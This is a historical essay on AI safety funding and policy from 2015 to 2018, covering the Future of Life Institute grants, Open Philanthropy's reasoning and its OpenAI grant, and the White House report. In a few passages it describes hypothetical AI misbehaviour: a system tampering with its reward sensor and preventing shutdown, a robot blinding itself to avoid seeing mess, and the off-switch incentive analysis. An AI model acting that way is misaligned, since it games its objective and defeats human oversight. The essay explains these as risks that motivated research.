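Many AI researchers thought even a modest sum was premature. In early 2015, newspapers were quoting Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, none of them AI researchers, on the dangers of AI. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* responded with specialists' views, which it introduced by saying that nothing showed superintelligence to be "a tangible threat, or even a serious research priority".

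Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the objection most memorably when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might become overcrowded one day, perhaps centuries from now, and people might die of pollution there, but Ng saw no productive way to work on the problem when nobody had yet set foot on the planet. He also thought that people were confusing intelligence with sentience, and that progress in intelligence was no sign of progress toward sentience.

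Ng's comparison combines two claims, that advanced AI is very far away and that nobody can do useful work on its safety until it is closer. His point about sentience is weaker, because the standard argument for AI risk does not assume that machines will be conscious.

Supporters of the research answered the first claim with surveys. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of AI experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Pueyo reports median answers of a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) stressed that the most-cited researchers strongly expected such machines this century but found it very difficult to predict when, which made them far less confident than Ng's comparison implied.

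These surveys were weak evidence about dates. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied, and one of the organisers wrote *Superintelligence*. A 2016 survey gave a different impression. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had sat on the 2009 panel and signed the open letter, asked fellows of AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni concluded that the experts saw no threat, but he had asked them about timing, and people who expect a danger in 40 years may still want to prepare for it.

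A larger survey that year, of 352 machine-learning researchers, found an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years. Respondents from Asia expected this in about 30 years and North Americans in about 74. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. With experts so divided, neither people who dismissed the risk nor fundraisers who cited the open letter as proof of alarm could fairly claim that the field agreed with them.

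No survey could answer Ng's second claim, because researchers can agree that a problem is real without knowing how to work on it. Russell later compared the situation to one in which people are already planning to move the whole human race to Mars and nobody has thought about what they will breathe. The comparison works only if researchers can already do useful work on the problem, and the best way to find out was to invite them to try.

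### The grant competition

The Future of Life Institute set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for a first round of grants. About 300 teams applied for a total of roughly $100 million, according to the Future of Life Institute (2015). Expert reviewers chose the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May, and a panel met in late June and selected 37 winners, about one in eight applicants. The July announcement put the awards at about $7 million, though the institute's later archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million.

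Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this after concluding that the panel would otherwise have to reject good proposals. Its money also solved a problem with Musk's, which had to be paid out in equal instalments of $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that this schedule made it almost impossible to spend the whole amount if any project lasted only one or two years.

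The following table sorts the winners by main subject, using their titles and summaries. Several could fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Awards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning human values or building in ethical rules | 9 | Stuart Russell, Berkeley: aligning an AI's values with people's |
| Reliability, verification, security and explanation | 9 | Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State: systems that notice unfamiliar situations |
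| Economics, law, weapons and professional ethics | 6 | Heather Roff, Denver: meaningful human control of weapons |
| Theory and models of highly advanced AI | 4 | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI: machines that do not resist correction |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | Seth Baum: possible routes to superintelligence |
| Conferences and education | 4 | Anna Salamon: rationality training for AI researchers |
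| Research centre | 1 | Nick Bostrom, Oxford, with Cambridge: AI policy |

Most of the awards would have made sense to someone who never expected superintelligence. The clearest exceptions are the eight awards for work on advanced AI and forecasting and the one for Bostrom's centre, together about a quarter of the list. The centre received the largest award, $1.5 million, which was more than a fifth of the total. The 32 ordinary research projects received roughly $150,000 each, usually spread over two or three years. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported that Grace's $49,310 would pay for one part-time researcher for a year.

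The winners included at least five members of the 2009 panel: Dietterich, Selman, David Parkes, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. The panel had asked for better ways of checking complex systems, and the Future of Life Institute was now funding that work.

### What the projects produced

Russell's group at Berkeley published one of the best-known results. In its "off-switch game", a robot is considering an action without knowing its value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

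In general, waiting is never worse for such a robot, because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The robot's uncertainty about what people want therefore gives it a reason to leave its off-switch alone. This incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain of U, and it can reverse if the person often makes mistakes. The off-switch game is a small, precise exception to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, and one that other researchers could check and criticise.

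At Oxford, Owain Evans and his colleagues worked on the related problem of how a program can learn what people want by watching them. The program will make mistakes if it assumes that people always act sensibly. For example, it might conclude that someone who keeps putting off work does not want to finish it. Evans's group built models that allow for procrastination and false beliefs. Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, used grant money for a workshop on reliable machine learning at one of the field's main conferences in 2016.

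Open Philanthropy recorded in a follow-up that by the end of 2016, after eighteen months, the grant winners had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops.

The competition also helped bring in larger sums. Farquhar found that the competition supplied most of the money for technical safety research at universities in 2016. That year Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy over five years (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). An official at the National Science Foundation contacted him, partly because of the open letter, and he persuaded the foundation to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals.

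All this was good evidence against Ng's claim that there was nothing to do. Established researchers had proposed projects, reviewers had told strong proposals from weak ones, and journals and conferences had accepted the results. The number of papers is weaker evidence of whether the money changed what people worked on. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, for instance, proposed to extend a verification tool he had already used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The project was sensible, but he might have pursued it anyway. Open Philanthropy became more concerned about proposals that mentioned AI safety but in practice continued the researchers' existing work.

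The rules of the competition may have encouraged this. The institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several strong teams withdrew. The average project received about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. That is enough to adjust an existing research programme but seldom enough to start one. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets also partly explained why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances that had changed many minds.

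The review was not fully independent. Daniel Dewey of FHI helped run the competition, and his own institute led the centre that won the largest award. Open Philanthropy listed this and many other personal connections among the applicants and its own staff. Some overlap was unavoidable in such a small field, and Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community, though it had paid for some of the grants itself.

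Peer reviewers could judge whether a proof was correct or an experiment sound, but not whether it would matter for a machine that nobody had designed. The off-switch game, for example, assumes a robot that reasons about probabilities in a particular way, and future systems might not. Open Philanthropy considered this the greatest risk of its grant, writing that the research "may simply turn out not to contribute usefully" to AI safety. One of the winners, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, took up Ng's question directly. He planned to model how much safety work should happen now and how much should wait. He pointed out that research on distant problems can be done later, when more people will be available to do it, while research on near ones has to happen soon or not at all.

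## Open Philanthropy's change of mind, 2012–2020

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky advised donors not to support the Singularity Institute. Four years later he made AI risk a top priority of Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder. Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2011 the couple had set up a foundation, Good Ventures, which partnered with Karnofsky's charity evaluator, GiveWell. The partners named their joint project Open Philanthropy in 2014, according to the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving*, and it separated from GiveWell in June 2017.

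In 2016, Karnofsky explained his reversal in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He thought his opinions deserved a long account because the foundation had deliberately given a few people, including him, great influence over its choice of causes and grants. He compared it to an investment firm, whose strategy may change when its leaders' view of the world changes. Karnofsky mainly had to convince himself, a few colleagues and two donors, whereas an academic funder would have had to convince a committee of reviewers.

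### The first rule

Karnofsky met the Singularity Institute's supporters in 2007 and agreed with more of their argument than his later critique suggests. He accepted that extremely powerful machines were possible in principle and that nobody could assume they would have good goals. But he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so he looked at who endorsed them and found almost nobody with relevant expertise.

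Karnofsky applied a rule that many sensible funders follow. The more important a topic is, the more likely some community of experts has studied it. If those experts do not endorse an idea, they probably have strong arguments against it that they have not bothered to publish. By 2012 he thought he had found one of these arguments himself, in his distinction between a tool that recommends plans and an agent that carries them out. Friends in technical jobs found the distinction intuitive, and none of the institute's supporters had given him a good answer to it.

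Karnofsky began to doubt the rule after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, and did not seem to have specific reasons for dismissing the danger. Open Philanthropy started a brief investigation in January 2014 and interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich. In June Karnofsky wrote that he was trying to find out whether the field's inactivity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from a failure to act when action might help, and he guessed it was the latter.

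The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later that year greatly surprised Karnofsky. He had skimmed the book before publication, thought it was a clearer version of what the institute had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and Russell agreed that aligning a machine's values with people's was a real problem. Friends told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher using his own distinction between tools and agents. The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist, though he did not read the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom.

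Karnofsky concluded that no academic field was responsible for studying AI risk. The subject mixed technical and social problems, had no bearing on any recognisable near-term problem, and did not fit naturally into any branch of computer science. He thought that nobody clearly qualified as an expert on it, and that nobody had thought harder about it than Bostrom and the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had earlier criticised.

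He gave other reasons too. Deep learning produced programs whose workings were hard to inspect, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, seemed to make an agent easier to build than a tool. Both weakened his 2012 objection. The institute had also become better run. After reading about the history of philanthropy and science, he had come to think that people sometimes achieve a great deal by reasoning about a distant problem without the constant feedback he had once thought essential.

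### How much silence proves

Karnofsky had changed his mind about how much to infer from experts' silence, and a little arithmetic shows why this mattered. Suppose a funder gives an unfamiliar idea a 20% chance of being sound. Experts who examine a sound idea endorse it, experts who examine an unsound one say nothing, and experts who never look also say nothing. If the chance that they have looked is *e*, then after hearing nothing the funder should put the probability that the idea is sound at

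0.2 × (1 − e) / (1 − 0.2 × e).

The experts' silence cuts the probability from 20% to about 2% if they have very probably looked (e = 0.9), but only to about 18% if they probably have not (e = 0.1). Karnofsky's conversations in San Francisco moved him from roughly the first view to roughly the second.

But expert silence does not raise the probability above 20% in either case. Learning that experts have not considered an idea removes a reason to reject it, but is not evidence that the idea is true. It would also remove that reason for rejecting many bad theories, since experts ignore most of what strangers send them. A funder who drops the old rule therefore needs another way to screen out bad ideas.

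Karnofsky said he was still unwilling to bet on an odd idea he had not investigated thoroughly, but would now investigate such ideas sooner and demand less proof that experts had merely failed to engage with them. The weakness of this policy is that investigations are expensive, and a foundation with a small staff can look into only a few unrefuted ideas. Karnofsky proposed to give more weight to those that attracted serious attention within effective altruism. The views of one community thus partly replaced the silence of academic experts as his first way of screening ideas.

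He acknowledged the risk that his friends had influenced him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy, and he called his changing social circle a real but relatively minor factor. He also asked himself whether he had resisted the idea too long out of stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people, and decided that it did not feel that way. Because people are poor judges of their own motives, the sentence from June 2014 is better evidence. When he wrote it, he was treating the experts' silence as an open question and did not yet know how they would receive *Superintelligence*.

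The new way of reasoning went too far in one part of Open Philanthropy's early investigation, where Karnofsky and his colleagues considered what the signatories of the 2015 open letter had meant. If the signatories supported research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. But if they had signed without thinking about it, their lack of engagement was also a reason for concern "in itself", because the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so. That is a reasonable argument that the subject was neglected, but not that the danger was real. A funder that counts both expert support and expert indifference in favour of a cause will struggle to discover that the cause is a mistake.

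The old rule had not entirely failed. By 2015 Russell, a recognised expert, had endorsed the central worry, and dozens of others had called for related research. A funder who still followed the rule might also have become more interested that year, though with less confidence.

### Transformative AI

In May 2016 Karnofsky published two posts that made the case for AI as a priority. The first, which Coefficient Giving still hosts, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that left so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition. An AI system would qualify if it met any one of three conditions:

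- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that causes such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It was itself the main cause of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The definition does not require an AI to be conscious or generally superior to people. A program that was brilliant at designing experiments and useless at everything else could meet it. Karnofsky wanted the definition to be this broad because he thought AI could have an enormous effect on the world in many ways, some of which did not require copying most of what human brains do.

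The broad definition also made a high probability easier to defend, since a wide category is more likely to occur than a narrow one. But it included kinds of AI that did not pose the danger most people in this history were worried about. Karnofsky wrote in the second post that the risk of a catastrophic accident made sense only for some of the AI he would call transformative. His headline probability was therefore for the arrival of transformative AI, not for machines escaping human control. He thought the overall likelihood of such an escape was not high, because he expected people to take precautions, but he gave no number for it.

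### What the 10% did

Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI within twenty years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%.

He first used the 10% estimate to answer his own earlier objection about Pascal's mugging. He had argued against investing based on a probability he could not estimate, but he now thought he could tell 10% apart from smaller numbers. For example, he gave no more than a 5% chance that within twenty years meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat, or that a broad and extremely effective cancer drug would reach the market. He also named findings that would have lowered his estimate for AI, such as a longer and more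 varied list of unsolved technical problems. The lives-per-dollar estimates of 2009 and 2011 had not included any list of findings that would lower them.

The figure also made the problem urgent. Philanthropists often need decades to build a field, so Karnofsky regarded twenty years as soon. If the chance had been negligible, he would still have funded the cause, but not as one of his highest priorities. The figure also helped answer the objection that present research would be useless because AI would have changed so much by the time it became dangerous. That objection is strong if transformative AI is a century away, but much weaker if it arrives in fifteen years, because engineers may still be using methods related to today's.

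Karnofsky argued that the stakes in AI risk were high enough, compared with his other causes such as US policy, to more than make up for a 10% chance that the work would be relevant. If the true chance were 1%, the floor he held more firmly, the work would be worth a tenth as much over the period his estimate covered. Someone who believed the stakes were thousands of times higher than in other causes would still fund the work at 1%, but someone who thought them twenty times higher would not.

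To estimate the value of a grant, a donor would need at least two probabilities besides the 10% chance of transformative AI: the chance that such AI leads to catastrophe and the chance that the grant prevents it. Karnofsky estimated neither. His case was much better than the Singularity Institute's on when powerful AI might arrive, but like theirs, it did not establish what effect a donation would have.

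### Three junior advisers

In making his forecast, Karnofsky used a survey of experts by Müller and Bostrom. He considered the answers of its "TOP100" group, the most-cited researchers, the most useful available. Asked for the year by which there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs, this group gave a median answer of 2024 and a mean of 2034, both within the twenty years of his forecast.

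But he gave the survey little weight. He thought the respondents had answered without much thought and hadn't broken the question into parts. Those who agreed to answer may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early. They may also have ignored the rush of money and researchers into the field, which would make their dates too late. He found trends in computer hardware even less helpful, since a computer could match the brain's processing power without anyone knowing how to program it.

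Karnofsky relied mainly on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and as relatively junior researchers who were not a representative sample. With three other early-career researchers, they listed the "core open problems" in AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do but machines then could not.

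The important question was whether progress would require hundreds of specialised inventions or only a few general ones. Deep learning gave some support to the second view. In a standard test of image recognition, the best program's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained person. Related methods had cut errors in speech recognition and helped a program beat one of the world's best Go players. The advisers' list of problems was not obviously long, many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. Together, the group's opinions pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

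This method was better than a quick survey in one respect, because the advisers had spent months on the question. But six young researchers whom a funder knows and trusts can share the same blind spots, and people who build their careers on a technique tend to expect a lot of it. The group also had not published its list, so outsiders could not check it. Karnofsky conceded that his view depended on too many undocumented conversations for the post to be highly convincing to others, and that he did not expect readers to adopt his opinion of his advisers.

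He also considered the objection that AI researchers had raised false alarms before. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, formerly head of MIRI, had studied the history and found one period of clearly excessive optimism, which ended in the 1970s, and more cautious forecasts after that. Karnofsky admitted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed the early optimists had it existed then. He thought this history justified some discount, but not putting the chance far below 10%.

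### Importance, neglect and tractability

Open Philanthropy judged every cause by its importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much additional work would help). In the second post, Karnofsky rated AI as extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable.

In assessing the importance of AI risk, Karnofsky gave misuse as much prominence as accidents. He thought an authoritarian government or a terrorist group with transformative AI could do almost unlimited damage, even if the AI obeyed perfectly. He gave less attention to harm from lost jobs because he expected it to come more gradually and to attract other funders.

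He explained accidents using the example of a program that DeepMind had trained to play Atari games by rewarding high scores. A much more capable system, acting in the real world, might find that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and then preventing anyone from switching it off or repairing it. Mathematically, this would be a correct solution to the problem its makers had set. The system might not discover this solution until it became more sophisticated, so it could pass all its tests and fail later.

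The work seemed neglected because only a few organisations dealt directly with such risks, most of them had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning. Elon Musk, the only other large private funder Karnofsky knew of, was now concentrating on OpenAI. But Karnofsky recognised that several rich AI laboratories had expressed interest in safety, and that the foundation's grants would be superfluous if these laboratories did all the useful work.

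Tractability had long been his main doubt. He had changed his mind partly because of the twenty-year forecast and partly because advisers had shown him problems that researchers could start on, such as making programs detect when a situation differs from their training. He also believed that even if the early research proved useless, it would create a group of people who understood the subject and could respond when more was known. He thought philanthropy was especially good at patiently supporting young fields.

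Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* later gave a historical example of such preparation. As the Soviet Union fell apart, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the fate of its nuclear weapons. The task force's report had an "astounding effect" on Senator Sam Nunn, by his own account, and contributed to the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped to secure those weapons. The example shows that a foundation can have experts ready when politicians need them. It is a less helpful guide to AI in 2016, because the weapons already existed and the crisis was under way when the foundations acted.

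This fitted a policy that Open Philanthropy called hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most of its grants may achieve little, in the hope that a few will succeed well enough to make up for the rest. Investors in start-ups do much the same, but they learn within a few years which companies have failed, while a funder of AI safety might wait decades. And because a funder following this policy expects many failures, a disappointing grant is little evidence that the policy is wrong.

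Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, addressed this problem the following year in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017). He explained that nobody can run several experiments on the long-term future of civilisation to see which grants work. The foundation would instead measure how the research field grew in size and quality, although a field can grow without making anyone safer.

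### Twenty-five conversations and a list of doubts

Before publishing, Karnofsky's team sought out AI researchers it did not know well and made a special effort to find sceptics. It asked for 35 conversations and had held 25 when the second post appeared. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior company researchers, and the rest with students and junior researchers. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. Most people seemed to support its general aims, and Karnofsky became slightly more confident.

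He was right to make it only slightly. A few prominent researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical had declined to talk, and their views probably differed from those he heard. Most of those who did talk had spent little time on the question, and the conversations were often short. He had discounted the Müller and Bostrom survey because people answered it off the cuff, but much of this agreement was off the cuff too. The researchers also knew that the foundation planned to spend money in their field, which may have discouraged frank objections. The conversations were good evidence that a respectable researcher could take the foundation's money without embarrassment, but much weaker evidence about the risk.

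Karnofsky published a list of reservations with his case:

- He and his staff might be in an "echo chamber", with their closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing their views.
- Exaggerated media stories about AI could lead to premature regulation, and publicity for the risks could encourage such stories.
- Laboratories and other donors might do the work anyway.
- It might be futile to make plans about a distant and poorly understood technology.
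- Preventing catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy, which would make early research a poor use of money.

The worry about regulation affected what he was willing to fund. He thought that AI systems in 2016 did a lot of good and posed few risks, so regulating them would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. People paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, and might bring about the regulation he wanted to avoid. He was therefore interested in supporting independent policy analysts even if, for the foreseeable future, they only argued against government intervention.

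### Where the money went

At first the foundation committed its senior staff's time more than its money, because it knew of few projects ready for a large grant. The table lists the main grants up to 2020.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million | Part of the research competition |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5.6 million | A research centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell |
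| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | General support and a seat on the board |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | General support |
| 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | £1.6 million | Reserves and new staff |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | up to £13.3 million | Expansion, partly outside AI |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million | A Washington think tank |
| 2019 | Doctoral students | $2.3 million | Fellowships |
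| 2019 | University of California, Berkeley | $1.1 million | Research under Jacob Steinhardt |
| 2020 | Doctoral students | $2.3 million | Fellowships |

The fellowship figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, and the MIRI figure from its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Another large grant went to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. Dewey explained that the foundation was choosing academics through long personal conversations because its interests were unusual and hard to put into a public call for proposals. He was optimistic about doctoral students, who could start thinking about the problem early in their careers. He was much less sure how to create a field of AI strategy and policy, since no academic discipline seemed to have the right people for it.

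The yearly amounts varied widely because multi-year grants appear in the year the foundation awarded them. The dollar grants in the table total about $34 million for 2017, $58 million for 2019 and $2 million for 2020. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical analysis of 107 grants, found that the annual total rose by an average of $9.3 million a year between 2015 and 2021, after adjusting for inflation. With seven years of data, this trend accounted for only 42% of the variation in the annual total, and a slope that steep could have arisen by chance about one time in nine. The size of the typical grant showed no trend.

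AI was still a modest part of the foundation's work. The foundation recommended well over $100 million in grants to all causes in 2018 (Karnofsky, 2019, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*). *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* later put its AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, or 12% of the foundation's giving, with $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024. The average grant was $1.67 million but the median was only $257,000, so a few very large grants made up much of the total.

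One recipient in the table, Steinhardt, had helped to make the case for the programme as one of the three advisers behind the 10% estimate. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records his three-year grant, made after he had become a professor. He was well qualified, and the grant paid for students to work on topics such as robustness and learning human values. Still, it illustrates how few people the foundation relied on, both to tell it that the problem was urgent and to work on it.

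### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

The OpenAI grant was the foundation's boldest in this period because OpenAI was trying to build the technology the foundation feared. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a non-profit that spent most of its effort advancing the state of the art in AI. It had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support of $10 million a year for three years. Under the proposal, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with another director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, the donors' foundation, announced the grant in the same terms.

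Open Philanthropy (2017) said its case for the grant depended more on its partnership with OpenAI than on anything OpenAI would do with the money. It thought that companies and laboratories at the forefront of AI would become essential to safety because researchers would need to work there, the laboratories' involvement would make the subject respectable, and they would influence policy if transformative AI came soon. It considered only OpenAI and DeepMind to be clearly at the forefront. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

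The foundation expected people to ask why this grant was so much larger than its others, and it answered by returning to the twenty-year forecast. It argued that its work mattered most if transformative AI came early, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied risk. It considered plans for more than ten years ahead unreliable, so a close relationship with an important laboratory seemed more useful than any particular line of research. OpenAI also had enough other funding that it would not depend too heavily on one donor.

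This reasoning follows from the 2016 case, but funding an AI developer carries a risk that funding a university does not. A donor wastes some money if a safety institute's theorems prove irrelevant, but makes the problem worse if an AI developer uses the donation to build powerful systems sooner and its safety work does not keep up. Dewey had argued that the worst outcome of building a safety field was that the problem would turn out to be easier than expected. That was a fair description of fellowships and workshops, but not of a general support grant to OpenAI.

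Open Philanthropy disclosed serious conflicts of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which laboratories were most important, so the conflicts affected the central claim in its case for the grant. Its judgment of OpenAI was defensible on public evidence, and later events confirmed it, but reviewers with no connection to either side could have supported it far more convincingly.

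Critics later complained that the foundation did not require staff with conflicts of interest to withdraw from a decision. In August 2017 it generally stopped publishing disclosures of such conflicts, and it removed most of the old ones from its website. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI with her brother and others to found Anthropic, a rival developer.

The dispute over what the grant achieved is partly about how much difference the money made. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion among effective altruists, one defender of the grant had reread correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The defender was sure that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, but thought it would most likely have had to raise money and create its for-profit company somewhat before 2019. A critic replied by comparing frontier research to drawing balls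 from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1% chance of being a winner. On those numbers, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one winner if OpenAI has no other money. If OpenAI can already pay for 200 draws, the grant raises its chance only from about 87% to 90%.

The grant's effect on OpenAI's survival therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could have spent. Its original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, which favours the defender. But if the grant money made little difference, the justification for the grant rests entirely on the board seat, as the foundation had said from the start. On the value of the seat, the defender could say only that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged other leaders to think about them, and added that a director's influence is hard to prove. The defender also recalled that OpenAI's chief executive,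 Sam Altman, had been relaxed about whether Karnofsky joined the board, which makes it unclear how much of the $30 million was needed to obtain the seat.

Open Philanthropy set itself a suitable test in 2017 by asking whether the partnership would lead to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. The public defence of the grant gives no examples of such differences. *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* quotes a later interview in which Karnofsky said the seat had let the foundation help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance.

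### The forecast after ten years

By late 2026, half of Karnofsky's twenty years had passed. AI systems could do much of the work of a programmer or a research mathematician, but they had not taken over most paid jobs or caused anything like a second industrial revolution, so transformative AI had not arrived by his detailed definition. His estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036 still looks too cautious, if anything. Andrew Ng's suggestion that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away has held up much less well.

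A single outcome can't show that a probability was correct, since even an event with a 10% chance sometimes happens. The reasoning behind the estimate is easier to check. Karnofsky's advisers had thought that a few general methods might let machines do a very wide range of intellectual work. Methods descended from the deep learning they were studying have since spread from images and games to language, programming and science. Six young researchers who had examined the question closely understood it better than many senior ones who had not, which supports Karnofsky's decision to stop treating the senior researchers' silence as evidence.

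Some of Karnofsky's reservations have held up better than others. The echo chamber did not lead him to expect AI too soon, although a group can forecast a technology well and still misjudge whom to fund. Governments did not rush into regulation after 2016, and other donors did not make the foundation unnecessary. The programme he started had made more than 240 grants worth over $370 million by November 2025, when Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, partly to attract more donors. In 2026, Manifund still described it as the largest funder of AI safety by far.

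Developers still cannot reliably make their most capable systems do what they intend, so preventing accidents has not proved easy. That counts against the fear that early research would address a problem that would have solved itself. It does not settle whether the research was futile, because developers would probably have the same difficulty if the early grants had achieved very little.

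## The White House and UK parliamentary reports, 2016–2018

On 12 October 2016, five months after Karnofsky made AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy, the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons each published a report on AI. Both reports acknowledged some people's fear that machines could escape human control, but neither proposed a budget or a law to address it.

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. White House officials had held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for comment. Most of the report is about jobs, self-driving cars, drones, biased programs and weapons. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

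### The same policies either way

The first of the council's two reasons was timing. It expected General AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, to be at least decades away, and the covering letter called such machines "very unlikely" within 20 years. But the council also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose even-odds date of 2040 was only 24 years away. It called these predictions highly uncertain and noted that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely beaten a coin-flip, which is an equally good reason to doubt the covering letter's 20-year forecast.

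The council's second reason was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, while paying for some research on more advanced systems and how people might manage them.

A little notation shows why this is attractive. Let *p* be the probability that the fears are justified. The expected value of a policy *a* is

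p × V₁(a) + (1 − p) × V₀(a),

where V₁ is its value if the fears are justified and V₀ its value if they are not. If one policy is best in both cases, it is best whatever *p* is, so nobody has to estimate *p*. Salamon had needed a 7% chance of catastrophe to make her case, and Karnofsky a 10% chance of transformative AI. The council needed no number at all. It was using the argument from usefulness today, which also suited a government that had to answer to voters who disagreed about the danger.

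The weak point in the council's argument is the word "almost". Suppose officials could add a $50 million research programme that would be worthless if the fears were unfounded. That would have been about 4% of the $1.2 billion the government expected to spend on unclassified AI research in 2016. If *p* is 1%, the programme is worth funding only if it would prevent at least $5 billion of harm if the fears are right. It is hard to say whether it would, but the answer again depends on *p*. The argument therefore doesn't settle which of the disputed policies to adopt, only those that both sides would want anyway.

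### What near-term work would miss

Near-term safety work does address a good deal of the long-term risk. The council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot as its example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision, and one that learned its job in a factory might be dangerous in an office. Solving these problems for cleaning robots would teach engineers something useful about more powerful machines. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, quoted a similar view from Kay Firth-Butterfield, who ran an ethics panel at the AI company Lucid. She thought that finding ways for current programs to explain their decisions would also make future systems easier to understand.

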